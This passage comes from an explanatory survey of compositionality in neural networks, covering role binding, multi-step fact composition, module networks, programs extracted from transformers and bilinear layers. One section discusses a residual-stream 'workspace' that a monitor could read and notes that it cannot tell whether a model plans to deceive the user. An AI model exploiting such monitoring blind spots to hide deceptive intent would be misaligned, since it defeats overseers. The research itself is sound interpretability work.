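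They compared the equation with a baseline that places all the familiar pairs correctly and puts the remaining words into the remaining positions at random. With n unseen pairs, the baseline has a 1 in n! chance of success, or 1 in 6 for three pairs. The equation clearly beat the baseline for nearly all the letter networks, for the full stops in all seven language models (apart from some first layers) and for five of the six GPT-OSS tasks. On the sixth task, arithmetic, its accuracy in a trial with two unseen pairs was 0.43, below the baseline of 0.5.

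Most of these networks therefore bind words to roles in a regular way. But the researchers withheld the pairs only from the equation, and the networks had already been trained on them. Earlier studies had found that networks often fail on new combinations. In one, networks trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject made errors when it was an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may develop regular vectors only for the combinations in its training data. If so, its representations could be compositional even though it cannot extend them to new cases.

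### Words without their roles

Some methods for reading a model's internal state produce only a list of words. In 2026 Wes Gurnee and colleagues identified a small part of the residual stream, which they call a workspace, whose directions correspond to words that the model is disposed to produce. A monitor could use it to see which concepts are active before the model answers. But a list of concepts would not distinguish "the model plans to deceive the user" from "the user plans to deceive the model", because both involve the same ones.

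In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) tested whether the workspace records who does what to whom. They trained linear probes on the last token's vector in sentences about pairs such as a doctor and a nurse, and compared different parts of that vector. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50.

| Source | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | 0.989 | 0.975 | 0.978 |
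| Everything outside the workspace | 0.984 | 0.949 | 0.974 |
| Random directions, as many as in the workspace | 0.643 | 0.589 | 0.590 |
| Workspace | 0.587 | 0.573 | 0.574 |

The models clearly record the roles, but mostly outside the workspace, the part of the vector that is easiest to read. The additive encoding may therefore describe the workspace fairly well but the whole vector poorly.

The probes did not learn a general notion of agent, however. When Dawlah and colleagues trained them on two pairs of people and tested them on a third, accuracy fell below chance, even for the whole vector. Tensor products give one reason why such probes need not transfer. In the example with cats and dogs, the difference between the two sentences is

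(cats − dogs) ⊗ (subject − object)

The second factor is the same for a doctor and a nurse, but the first is different. A linear probe that has learned one of these differences may therefore be useless for the other, even if the model uses the same roles throughout.

Dawlah and colleagues also removed the most active workspace directions while the models answered questions about roles. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, removing them at the token for the person in question reduced accuracy from 0.990 to 0.740, so the workspace contributes something to that model's answers. In the other two models, they found no damage specific to roles. Pushing along workspace directions to change the stored roles had no more effect than control edits, but these edits may have been too weak, because a check on the strength of the editing method failed in all three models.

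### Adjectives, nouns and uneven answers

Regular internal structure also does not guarantee good answers. *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) compared internal structure with answers in four families of older open models, using three tests of what follows from an adjective and a noun. The first checks whether the noun still applies without the adjective. A runner who set a new record set a record, but police who arrested an alleged thief may not have arrested a thief. The second checks whether the adjective still applies when the noun becomes more general. A red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant is not a small animal. The third checks whether a model overextends the pattern, since a trenchcoat is a coat but a turncoat is not.

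On the first test, the models' scores varied enormously (the measure is weighted F1, which runs from 0 to 100):

| Family | Base model | Trained to follow instructions | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 | 77.97 | 18.01 | 78.49 |
| CodeLlama | 78.49 | 75.36 | 54.92 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 77.58 | 20.87 | 12.62 |
| Gemma 2 | 78.49 | 29.61 | 59.76 |

Dhar and colleagues also trained linear classifiers to predict the right answers to the first two tests from the models' internal vectors. For the third test, they measured how similar the words' vectors were. These internal measures were consistently above chance and changed little between versions of a model. Dhar and colleagues conclude that the models reliably represent the combined meanings but often fail to use them in their answers.

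The scores are weak evidence for the second half of that conclusion. Three models scored exactly 78.49, as they would if each gave the same answer to every question. If so, a large drop in another version could reflect a different default answer, with no change in what the model understands. The classifiers have a weakness too, because they could sometimes succeed by recognising a word such as "alleged" without combining it with the noun. Dhar and colleagues acknowledge that their probes do not show whether the models use this information, and suggest activation patching to find out.

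## Do networks solve composite tasks by composing steps?

A language model that completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" may have first worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it may have memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin. If f takes a city to its state and g takes a state to its capital, the answer for a city x is g(f(x)) either way, but a model that uses the direct link doesn't have to compute f(x). The tensor product equation doesn't determine which method the model uses.

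### What behaviour can show

In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published SCAN, a set of commands such as "jump twice" that a network must translate into actions, here JUMP JUMP. Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019) recount in *Compositionality decomposed* that networks did almost perfectly when the test commands were a random sample. They did very poorly when the commands called for longer action sequences than those in training, or combined words that the networks had learned only in isolation.

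Hupkes and colleagues devised five tests using a language of operations on strings. In "echo append C, prepend B, A", the innermost part, "prepend B, A", gives A B. Appending this to C gives C A B, and "echo" repeats the last letter to give C A B B. The best of three networks, a transformer, was right on 72% of sequences containing pairs of operations it had never seen together, and on 50% of sequences with more operations than any in training. Another test, for local compositionality, replaced an inner part with the network's own output for it, such as A B for "prepend B, A". A network that works locally should give the same final output after the replacement, but none of the three did so reliably.

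Neither a high score nor a low one would settle whether a network composes steps. Hupkes and colleagues point out that a network may learn a frequent pair of operations, such as "repeat copy", as a single operation, which does no harm as long as the pair is common. Conversely, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, imagine a system that represents colour and shape separately but calls a blue circle red because it expects blue to be rare.

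### Partial results in arithmetic

Steps inside a network are easier to look for when the meaning of every part of an expression is a number. Russin, Fernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional Processing Emerges in Neural Networks Solving Math Problems*, asked whether networks evaluate expressions such as "4*5+2*3" by computing partial results, here 20 and 6. They studied two transformers already trained on a large collection of mathematics problems, one of which had a built-in mechanism for tensor products.

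The test problems had six forms, such as (a + b)/c, with about 200 examples of each. If the vector at the plus sign holds the sum, the vectors for sums of 5 and 6 should be more similar than those for sums of 5 and 12. Russin and colleagues therefore compared the distances between vectors at an operator with the differences between that operator's results. The correlation was 0.31 in both models. When they instead used the results of the other operators in the same problems, it fell to 0.12 and 0.17. In problems of the form (a + b)/c + d, the vectors at the division sign seemed to reflect a + b in the first layer and the quotient in later ones, as step-by-step evaluation would require.

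These traces are real but weak, and they were not stronger where accuracy was higher. The standard transformer solved 98.5% of the problems of the form (a + b*c)/d, with correlations between 0.17 and 0.30. It solved only 38% of those of the form a + b*c, where the correlations were 0.25 and 0.38. Both models also did much worse on problems with larger numbers or more terms than those in training. Probes can find information that a model does not use, and Russin and colleagues did not alter any vectors to check whether the models used the partial results.

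### Removing one subtask

Lepori and colleagues tested whether a network keeps its subtasks in separate sets of weights, a property they call structural compositionality. In one task, a network was given four pictures, each showing two shapes. In three of them, one shape was inside the other and touching it, and the network had to find the odd one out. The network could learn "inside" and "touching" separately, or learn a single template for the combination.

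After training the network, they froze its weights and searched for a small subset that could judge "inside" alone. They then ran two checks:

- The subset by itself should do well when the odd picture breaks the "inside" rule and badly when it breaks the "touching" rule.
- The rest of the network, with the subset removed, should show the opposite pattern.

They repeated this for other pairs of visual rules, and for sentences in which the subject and verb (or a noun and a word such as "themselves") had to agree in number. Most results fit the prediction, although the separation was rarely perfect. In one image network, the rule about touching had its own small subset, while the rule about the number of shapes seemed to be spread more widely. Vision transformers, one type of image network, never learned the tasks well enough to test. Pretraining made the subsets more distinct in language models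 but not in image networks.

The search is a kind of training, so it might create the ability it is meant to find, as flexible maps can in causal abstraction. Lepori and colleagues checked for this by running the same search on networks with random weights. Three sets of results, including the one for the number of shapes, did not differ significantly from these controls. The method also finds only the subtasks that a researcher thinks to look for.

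A network can use separate subsets of weights for different operations without reusing each subset wherever its operation is needed. Róbert Csordás and colleagues found in 2021 that a network trained on both addition and multiplication used different weights for each. But on SCAN, the weights that handled one portion of the commands often failed on another. Removing a component can also be misleading if it has a backup, because the removal might do no visible harm even if the model normally uses that component. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) found that two language models with about 8 billion parameters could retrieve the same fact along several distinct paths through their layers.

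### Knowing both steps but not the answer

In 2022 Ofir Press and colleagues found that language models often answered both halves of a question correctly but failed on the whole. They called this the compositionality gap. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) measured the gap on 18 tasks in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* Some tasks combined two facts, such as a book's author and the author's birth year. Others used arithmetic (add 100, then double), words (find the opposite, then translate it into Spanish), or colours and spelling. The model saw ten solved examples before each question.

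The gap is the share of wrong answers to the whole question among the cases where the model can solve every step. For Llama 3 with 3 billion parameters, it ranged from 20% to 100%, depending on the task. Khandelwal and Pavlick compared more models on four of the tasks:

| Comparison | Gap for the first model | Gap for the second model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion and 405 billion parameters | 72% | 39% |
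| OLMo 2, 1 billion and 32 billion parameters | 74% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 31% |
| GPT-4o and o4-mini | 49% | 18% |

Increasing model size helped less and less, and Llama 3 did not improve at all between 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini are reasoning models, which can write out intermediate steps before answering, so their smaller gaps are weak evidence about whether a model can compose steps internally.

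Part of the gap comes from the format, because the model has to infer the rule from examples. When Khandelwal and Pavlick added instructions such as "Add 100, multiply by 2", the gap remained but shrank faster as models got larger, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 came much closer to closing it.

### When the intermediate answer is visible

Khandelwal and Pavlick then examined how models reach the answers they get right. They used the logit lens, which ranks possible next tokens by applying the model's final prediction step to a vector from an intermediate layer. If the model finds the opposite of "bogus" before translating it into Spanish, "authentic" should rise in the ranking before "auténtico" does. An intermediate answer scores 1 if it ranks first in some layer, 1/2 if its best rank is second, and so on.

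The 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 gave enough correct answers to analyse on twelve tasks. When it had to translate the opposite of a word into Spanish, the opposite was clearly visible as an intermediate answer in nearly every example. But when it gave the birth year of a film's director, the director almost never appeared. Few examples fell in between, with 82% scoring either below 0.1 or at least 0.5 for the visibility of the intermediate answer. Tasks with visible intermediate answers were only slightly more accurate (r² = 0.22, where 1 would be a perfect linear relation), so the model can succeed with or without a visible intermediate answer.

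The route depended much more on how the model's vectors for inputs and answers are arranged. Each token has an input vector, which the network starts from, and an output vector, which it uses to score the token as a prediction. For some tasks, adding the same fixed vector to any question's input vector gives a vector close to the answer's output vector. Intermediate answers were less visible in tasks that this shortcut fitted better (r² = 0.65). Four other models gave similar results. Khandelwal and Pavlick suggest that a model treats whatever it has learned to represent well as a basic unit, and composes steps for the rest. "Birth year of the director" would then be a single unit, much as some dictionaries list "kick the bucket" as a single entry.

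To check whether the visible intermediate answers mattered, they copied a state from a question asking for a word's opposite in German into a question asking for a different word's opposite in Spanish. This made the Spanish word for the first question's opposite more likely, as it should if the state contains the opposite. But the increase was only about a fifth as large as the drop for the original answer, and the German word became more likely too. When they copied a state between two arithmetic tasks, it mainly carried over the finished answer.

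Failing to find an intermediate answer with the logit lens is weaker evidence than finding one, because the lens can read only information stored in the same form as the model's predictions. When the vectors were decoded another way, the relation to the shortcut fell to r² = 0.30.

### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state containing Dallas. They replaced the model's MLP neurons with 30 million transcoder features and mapped how the active features influenced each other. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, while the word "capital" activated features that favour naming a capital. Together these led to "Austin". The map also contained a direct link from Dallas to "Austin", so the model used both routes in a single answer.

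The map describes the replacement features, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital stayed largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. In a test much like an interchange intervention, they replaced the Texas features with the California features from a question about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". Replacement features for places other than US states sometimes had to be activated more strongly.

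This evidence is detailed, but it concerns only one question. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the cases they published are successes. The method also takes the attention patterns as given, so it does not explain why information moves from one token to another.

*MicroLens* (2026) repeated the test on more questions with Gemma-3-4B, a small open model. The model answered 25 of 46 questions about US cities correctly and 30 of 51 about cities elsewhere. When it erred, it usually gave the intermediate answer, such as "Florida" for the capital of the state containing Tampa. For the US questions, the state tended to appear in earlier layers than the capital, and replacing Texas with California again produced "Sacramento". For 77% of the non-US questions, the capital appeared at the same layer as the country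 or earlier, as expected from a memorised link between city and capital. A newer reading method, the J-lens, found Texas from layer 7 onwards, while the logit lens found it only from layer 22. Some answers that look direct through the logit lens may therefore have intermediate steps.

### Where the second fact is stored

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained eight-layer transformers on invented facts to find out why composition fails. The facts were meaningless symbols, but we can picture them as "Ada's teacher is Bo" and "Bo's city is Cairo". The training data included every fact on its own, but only some of the facts in two-step questions such as "What is the city of Ada's teacher?"

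After long training, the networks could answer new two-step questions only if the fact needed for the second step came from the group used in the two-step training questions. Otherwise their accuracy stayed near chance, even though they had learned both facts. The first fact could come from outside that group, although the networks took longer to learn those cases.

This happened because the networks retrieved facts in their lower layers. When a network is asked for Bo's city, its lower layers find Cairo, and its upper layers only turn the result into an output. When it is asked for the city of Ada's teacher, the lower layers find Bo, which takes until about layer 5. The upper layers then have to get from Bo to Cairo, but they never learned this step from training on single facts. The network has learned to apply g only to names that appear as words in the input, not to names its own earlier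 layers supply. In terms of the context principle, it has learned the fact in only one of the contexts where composition requires it.

Zhang and colleagues confirmed that the first step worked by replacing the vector for Bo with one from another fact about Bo. In well-trained networks, the answer usually stayed correct. They then made the upper four layers share weights with the lower four and ran the network twice, so that the second pass could use the facts in the lower layers. These looped networks succeeded on every type of two-step question.

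*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) reports something similar in a pretrained model, Qwen2.5-7B. It used 1,302 facts about authors that the model can recall. After a phrase such as "*Hamlet* was written by", the logit lens ranked the author among the top ten tokens for 78% of the works. In the middle of "The person who wrote *Hamlet* died in", it did so for at most 0.1%. Inserting the model's own representation of the author at that point raised accuracy on two-step questions from 27% to 39%.

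A model's answers may improve without the model starting to compose steps. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) describes another training method, which teaches a network to map each intermediate answer to itself. This helps with unfamiliar second steps, but the researchers who introduced the method attribute the improvement to a direct shortcut from question to answer.

### Newer models and longer chains

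The newest models in Khandelwal and Pavlick's comparison date from 2025. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, tested later models on questions that are hard to answer by association, such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. The models had to answer immediately, without writing any steps.

| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
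|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro got their scores with help from meaningless filler, the numbers from 1 to 300, placed after the question. Without it, Gemini scored 46% on two-step questions. These figures count every wrong answer, including those where the model lacked one of the facts, so they are not compositionality gaps.

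How well models compose facts also depends on the kind of intermediate answer. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training. The best models composed 80% of the facts when the intermediate answer was a country, but 5% when it was a year.

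Models also answer multi-step questions much better when the facts are in the prompt. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models with written reasoning switched off. They correctly answered at least 94% of questions with up to three steps when the prompt supplied the facts. Without those facts in the prompt, they answered 37–64% of two-step questions and at most 12% of those with four or more steps, although every fact was stored in their weights. This fits Zhang and colleagues' explanation, because an attention head in any layer can look up a fact in the prompt, while a fact in the weights is available only in the layers that store it.

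OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can follow longer chains. Subramani (2026) compared it with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in an informal test of 24 prompts, posted on LessWrong. One question required the model to identify the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in the inventor's surname, and name the element with that atomic number. Other versions described Belgrade indirectly, as the capital farthest down a certain river, and then described the river indirectly too.

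| What the question names | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The longest river through Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |

The correct answer is the same in every row, but Astra's accuracy falls as the chain gets longer. This suggests that Astra works through at least some of the steps, though the longer questions are also more unusual as text. On a separate lookup task with up to ten steps, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* reports that Astra made no errors, while GPT-5.5 scored 63%.

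Subramani suspects that Astra's looped design is responsible, because running the same layers again gives the model another chance to retrieve facts from the early layers. OpenAI instead credits the model's greater general intelligence. *Cross-Loop Query Handoff* (2026) offers evidence from inside two smaller looped models, called Ouro, on questions such as "What color is in Bob's box?" whose facts are in the prompt. In the first pass through their layers, the models answered nearly all one-step questions but failed on 42% and 35% of the two-step ones. The researchers then copied attention queries from a late pass on one question into an earlier pass on another. The models tended to look up the answer that belonged to the first question's intermediate result, and were less likely to repeat that question's final answer, so the queries seem to carry the intermediate result.

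## Does building a model from named modules give the modules their intended meanings?

Instead of hoping that a network will learn to compose steps, designers can build the steps in. Jacob Andreas and others did this in 2016 with neural module networks, which turn a question or sentence into a small program and run a trained module for each instruction. For "All the dogs are black", the program is

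equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))

To check the sentence "All the dogs are black" against a picture, the "find" module should pick out the dogs, "filter" should keep the black ones, and "count" should return the size of each group. The sentence is true if the two numbers are equal. The program determines how the modules combine, and their names suggest what each one means. But training usually corrects the modules only through the final answer, without specifying what "find" should pick out.

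### Errors that cancel

Suppose a picture contains ten objects, including two black dogs and one brown dog. A network might have learned to mark the objects it should leave unmarked. Its "find" marks whatever is not a dog, its "filter" also marks whatever is not black, and its "count" returns the number of unmarked objects.

| Instruction | Intended modules | Reversed modules |
|---|---|---|
| find[dogs] | marks the 3 dogs | marks the 7 other objects |
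| count | 3 | 10 − 7 = 3 |
| filter[black] | keeps 2 dogs marked | also marks the brown dog, making 8 |
| count | 2 | 10 − 8 = 2 |
| equal | false | false |

Neither "find" nor "count" does what its name suggests, but their errors cancel in every picture, so the final answers never reveal the reversed convention as long as every module follows it. This is a case of Hodges's representation problem, since the answers are the same whether a mark means "dog" or "not a dog". Someone who looked at the marks could work out the convention and rename the modules, but trained modules can also go wrong in less orderly ways.

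### Checking what the modules do

*Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) compared the outputs of individual modules with what people expected from their names. In the main task, a network was given two pictures and had to classify a sentence about them as true or false. The researchers supplied the correct programs, so only the modules could fail. An object detector proposed boxes around possible objects, and modules such as "find" gave each box a probability.

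For 536 examples, experts drew the boxes that each module should have chosen. The faithfulness score, F1, combines the share of a module's chosen boxes that were correct with the share of the correct boxes that the module chose. The best achievable score was 0.89 rather than a perfect 1 because the detector sometimes proposed no suitable box.

| Version of the network | Accuracy | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
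| Flexible "count" | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| "Count" only adds up probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| "Count" also allows for overlapping boxes | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| The same, with words stripped of context | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| The same, with "find" and "filter" pretrained | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| The same, with both changes | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The most accurate version was the least faithful. In one example, its "find" module gave meaningless probabilities for most boxes, yet its "count" module correctly returned three. This was possible because the flexible "count" also received visual information about each box, which let it perform the task meant for "find". In the homomorphism equation, by contrast, G receives only the meanings of the parts.

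The version that adds up probabilities has no adjustable numbers, so it cannot compensate for a bad "find". In the reversed network it would return 7 instead of 3, so training would have to correct "find". But it counts an object twice if two boxes cover it, and it counts twenty boxes with a probability of 5% each as one object. The next version corrects for this with fewer than 300 adjustable numbers.

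Context in the word vectors caused a similar problem. A transformer's vector for "car" in "red car" may contain information about "red", so "find[car]" can select only the red cars, and "filter[red]" then removes nothing. Subramanian and colleagues blanked out the words that a module was not supposed to use. Before this change, "find[llamas]" missed every llama in one picture, presumably because it selected only llamas that were eating. They also pretrained "find" and "filter" on other pictures in which the correct boxes were known.

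Even with all these changes, the faithfulness score was only about half the maximum. It also varied with the word given to the "find" module, from 0.71 for "dogs" to 0.05 for "safety pins", so the name "find" described the module fairly well for some inputs and badly for others.

In a second task, networks answered questions about a passage of text. The researchers measured how far each module's output was from the right words, so lower scores are better. Training some modules directly on the outputs they should produce improved the score from 11.2 to 6.5 without making the answers worse. Leaving out the modules for sorting and comparing worsened the score to 8.4, because other modules had to do their work. For example, to answer a question about the longest touchdown, "find[touchdown]" had to select only the longest touchdown instead of all of them.

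The evidence is mixed on whether faithful modules work better on new programs. In the text task, networks trained on "maximum" and "greater than" were tested on questions about "minimum" and "less than". Supervising the modules raised the networks' score from 32.3 to 78.3. In the picture task, more faithful networks did not do better on new kinds of program, and the least faithful one tended to do best.

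### Transformers that convert to code

Another approach restricts a network so that whatever it learns can be rewritten as a program. Weight-sparse transformers limit the number of connections, but *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) also limits what each part can compute. In its networks, the residual stream is a set of separate variables. Each attention head reads particular variables and follows a simple matching rule, and each MLP is a lookup table. During training, a head can mix several variables, but the mixture gradually narrows to one. The finished network can be converted into a Python program that computes the same function.

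The main tests used seven small tasks, such as reversing or sorting a list, with inputs of up to 8 tokens, or 16 for tasks with brackets. The programs were over 99% accurate on five tasks, 98.4% on another, and 75.7% on listing symbols by frequency. Standard transformers did better on most tasks, by more than 50 percentage points in the hardest setting. On a more realistic task, finding names in news sentences, the program had an F1 score of 76.1 out of 100, compared with 70.5 for the standard transformer.

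Denotational semantics can give every line of such a program an exact meaning, but the lines may still be hard to explain. In a sorting program of about 300 lines, one attention head looked for a 1 when filling early positions and for a 4 when filling later ones. This helps with short lists but isn't a general way to sort. In the program for names, a variable called Var3 grouped "at" and "In" with "Saturday" and "match". The program was more likely to label a word as a place if the previous word was in this group, so "preposition" would be a convenient name for the group, though an inaccurate one.

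Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, counted an answer as correct only if all its tokens were correct, and showed that the usual scores were also too high. They then changed the training data, and in some cases the model, to address the errors they found.

| Task | Correct tokens | Correct answers | Correct answers after changes |
|---|---|---|---|
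| Listing symbols by frequency | 82.9% | 16.5% | 57.6% |
| Addition | 75.1% | 2.7% | 76.3% |
| Addition with position hints | 91.5% | 39.7% | 84.2% |

Converting a network into a program can reduce accuracy if the network is still mixing options. Partway through training, one network for adding numbers of only one or two digits gave 90.5% correct answers, but the program extracted from it at that point gave 14.2%.

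A part can also work correctly and still contribute to a wrong answer. For the list 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the symbols in order of frequency are 4, 3, 1, but one program returned 4, 4, 1. An attention head had correctly counted four 4s. Without its contribution, 3 would have scored 15.89 for second place and 4 would have scored 15.80. But the program used the count to subtract 8.58 from the score for 3 and only 1.45 from the score for 4, so it put 4 in second place too. "Counts the 4s" is an accurate label for the head's output, but the error lies in how the program uses the count.

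The program has 96 attention and MLP components and over 2,000 lines. Lee and colleagues could explain particular errors but not the whole algorithm. Reading the code did help with a simpler task, counting how often each symbol occurred. Given seven 4s, the program counted them correctly but output six, because no training example had required the answer seven. After the researchers added examples with larger counts, five retrained networks gave correct outputs for all 335,922 possible lists of up to seven items drawn from six symbols.

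### Formulas for the parts

In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) designed a transformer whose variables are single numbers. Its attention heads copy numbers from one position to another, and its small MLPs usually combine two numbers at a time. After training, a search program finds a formula for each MLP. The extracted programs were perfectly accurate on 20 of 24 whole-number tasks. They scored 98% on balancing brackets and 99% on adding binary numbers, but 67% on dividing by three and 2% on a physics task about magnetism.

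One task was to decide whether exactly one of two binary digits, x and p, was 1. With rounded numbers, the program was

h = 3.57(p − 0.41)(x − 0.41) − 0.61
output = −0.56h + 0.17x + 0.17p

| x | p | h | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0 | −1.47 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 1 | −1.47 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.63 | −0.01 |

Apart from rounding, the whole program simplifies to x + p − 2xp, an exact formula for the task. The value h also has a formula, but no obvious name. Its strange constants make sense only because the last line compensates for them, much as the reversed "count" compensated for the reversed "find".

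The design also influences which parts a network learns. A network that had to output the larger of two numbers normally used an MLP. After the researchers removed the MLPs, an attention head learned to select the larger number and copy it.

### Extracting programs from ordinary transformers

These methods require an unusual network, but Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, started with small transformers that they had trained in the standard way. They first rewrote the whole network in a version of RASP, a programming language whose operations resemble those of a transformer. This translation is exact if the network's normalisation steps, which rescale its vectors, can be replaced by linear ones. They then removed everything that made little difference to the output and replaced complicated operations with simple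 ones where they could.

One four-layer network found the most frequent character in a text. Its full translation into a program had 16,201,616 lines, but three were enough to reproduce its behaviour. They counted how often each character appeared and chose the one with the highest count. Another network had learned which brackets could come next in text with brackets nested up to four deep. Its program compared the numbers of opening and closing brackets, and allowed the text to end only when they were equal.

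Huang and colleagues counted an extraction as successful if the program matched all the network's relevant predictions on at least 90% of inputs. They trained the networks on inputs of up to about 50 tokens and tested whether the networks also worked on inputs of up to 150.

| Type of task | Worked on longer inputs | Did not work on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, such as sorting and copying | 8 of 8 extracted | 0 of 3 extracted |
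| Formal languages, such as nested brackets | 9 of 14 extracted | 0 of 3 extracted |

A short program may therefore exist mainly when a network has learned a general method. A failed extraction is weaker evidence, because the extraction technique may have missed a short program. Each network had also learned only one task. The researchers think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple program, though parts of one might.

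### When a language model writes the weights

In November 2026, researchers at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra could write the weights of a small network in a single reply, without training it or running any code. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) reproduced this with networks that play simplified Atari games. They then gave Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of a network that Astra had written for Breakout, in which a paddle keeps a ball in play, and asked each for an equivalent Python program. The models worked separately and could not run the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

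Both models also agreed with Astra's description of its design. Two units track the direction of the ball, four predict where it will land, and the second layer moves the paddle there. The parts have their intended meanings because Astra chose a job for each unit before setting its weights. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) suggests that such a network is a program in another form. In 21 transformers written for language tasks, 99% of the weights were exactly zero.

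Astra is worse at writing weights for tasks whose rules nobody can state. Its networks for recognising handwritten digits averaged 49.6% accuracy, compared with 96.7% for a trained network of the same design. Reading trained weights is also harder. From the weights of a network that had learned to play Whac-A-Mole, Astra correctly identified nine holes in a three-by-three grid. But it incorrectly inferred that the player caught a mole by stepping on it, when hitting it required a separate action. Goworek and colleagues conclude that Astra mostly recovers the layout of a game from the first layer of weights and misses much of how the game works.

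### Libraries that grow

Program search produces programs that contain no learned weights. *DreamCoder* (2020) describes a system that learns its own library of functions while solving a series of problems. In its "waking" phase, it searches for programs that solve the current problems, using a neural network to choose which components to try. In one "sleep" phase, it adds useful patterns from the programs it has found to the library as new functions. In another, it generates programs and trains the neural network on them. It learned libraries for areas including recursive programming, vector algebra and physics.

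Suppose such a system adds the function

f7(a, b) = if a > b then a else b

The definition gives f7 an exact meaning in every program that uses it, and replacing f7 with its definition never changes the result. A person still has to notice that f7 returns the larger of two numbers. If a later function applies f7 to each item of a list in turn, they also have to recognise that the result is the largest item. This becomes harder as functions build on each other, and some useful functions may have no familiar name. But errors are visible in the code, as they weren't in the module network. If one function reversed a result and another reversed it back, the code would contain both reversals.

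### Layers that only multiply and add

Exact analysis is also possible for some networks that do not convert to ordinary code. The nonlinear functions in ordinary neurons make it hard to tell from the weights how the inputs interact. In a bilinear layer, each neuron instead calculates two weighted sums and multiplies them. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, rewrite any output of such a layer as

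output = λ(1)(v(1)·x)² + λ(2)(v(2)·x)² + ...

Here x is the input, each v is a direction and each λ is a strength. The directions and strengths come from the weights alone, so the formula holds for every possible input, not just for a sample of data. If a neuron multiplies two inputs, a and b, the formula becomes

ab = ¼(a + b)² − ¼(a − b)²

If a is 1 and b is 0, the two terms are ¼ and −¼, so the output is 0. If both inputs are 1, the terms are 1 and 0, so the output is 1. The neuron therefore acts as "and" for inputs of 0 and 1, although neither squared term does so alone.

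Pearce and colleagues found a similar pattern in a small language model trained on simple stories. One input feature was active on negations such as "not", and another made words such as "bad" more likely. Together they activated an output feature that favoured words such as "good". The two main terms had strengths of 0.62 and −0.66, so they nearly cancelled when the second input feature was active without a negation. These two terms alone had a correlation of 0.66 with the output feature's activation. Pearce and colleagues chose this example for its clarity. They also found the features with sparse autoencoders, so the labels still depended on sample texts even though the formula did not.

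Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, stacked several bilinear layers and analysed them together. Their three-layer network recognised digits in photographs with 85.4% accuracy, compared with 87.3% for an ordinary network of the same depth. They then ranked the directions between the layers by their importance to the whole network, and found that they could remove about 70% of these directions without reducing accuracy.

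Between two of the layers, a standard matrix analysis gave an effective number of directions of about 100, while the new method, which looks at the whole network, gave 13. Some of the patterns in the first layer resembled edges or rough digits. The next two layers mostly added these patterns together, with little multiplication, which an analysis of one layer at a time would miss.

An exact formula does not guarantee that each direction has one meaning. The directions in Pearce and colleagues' formula must be at right angles to each other, which may not suit the concepts a network uses. Dooms and colleagues expect deeper networks to be harder to understand, even though the same kind of exact analysis applies to them. Each extra layer can double the number of inputs that the network multiplies together, from eight with three layers to 1,024 with ten.

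## When does meaning fail to divide among the parts?

Sometimes a whole has a clear meaning that none of its parts seems to supply. Linguists have raised such cases as objections to compositionality. Its defenders can explain most of them, though each explanation has drawbacks. Researchers who analyze the parts of neural networks find similar cases and face much the same choices.

### Idioms

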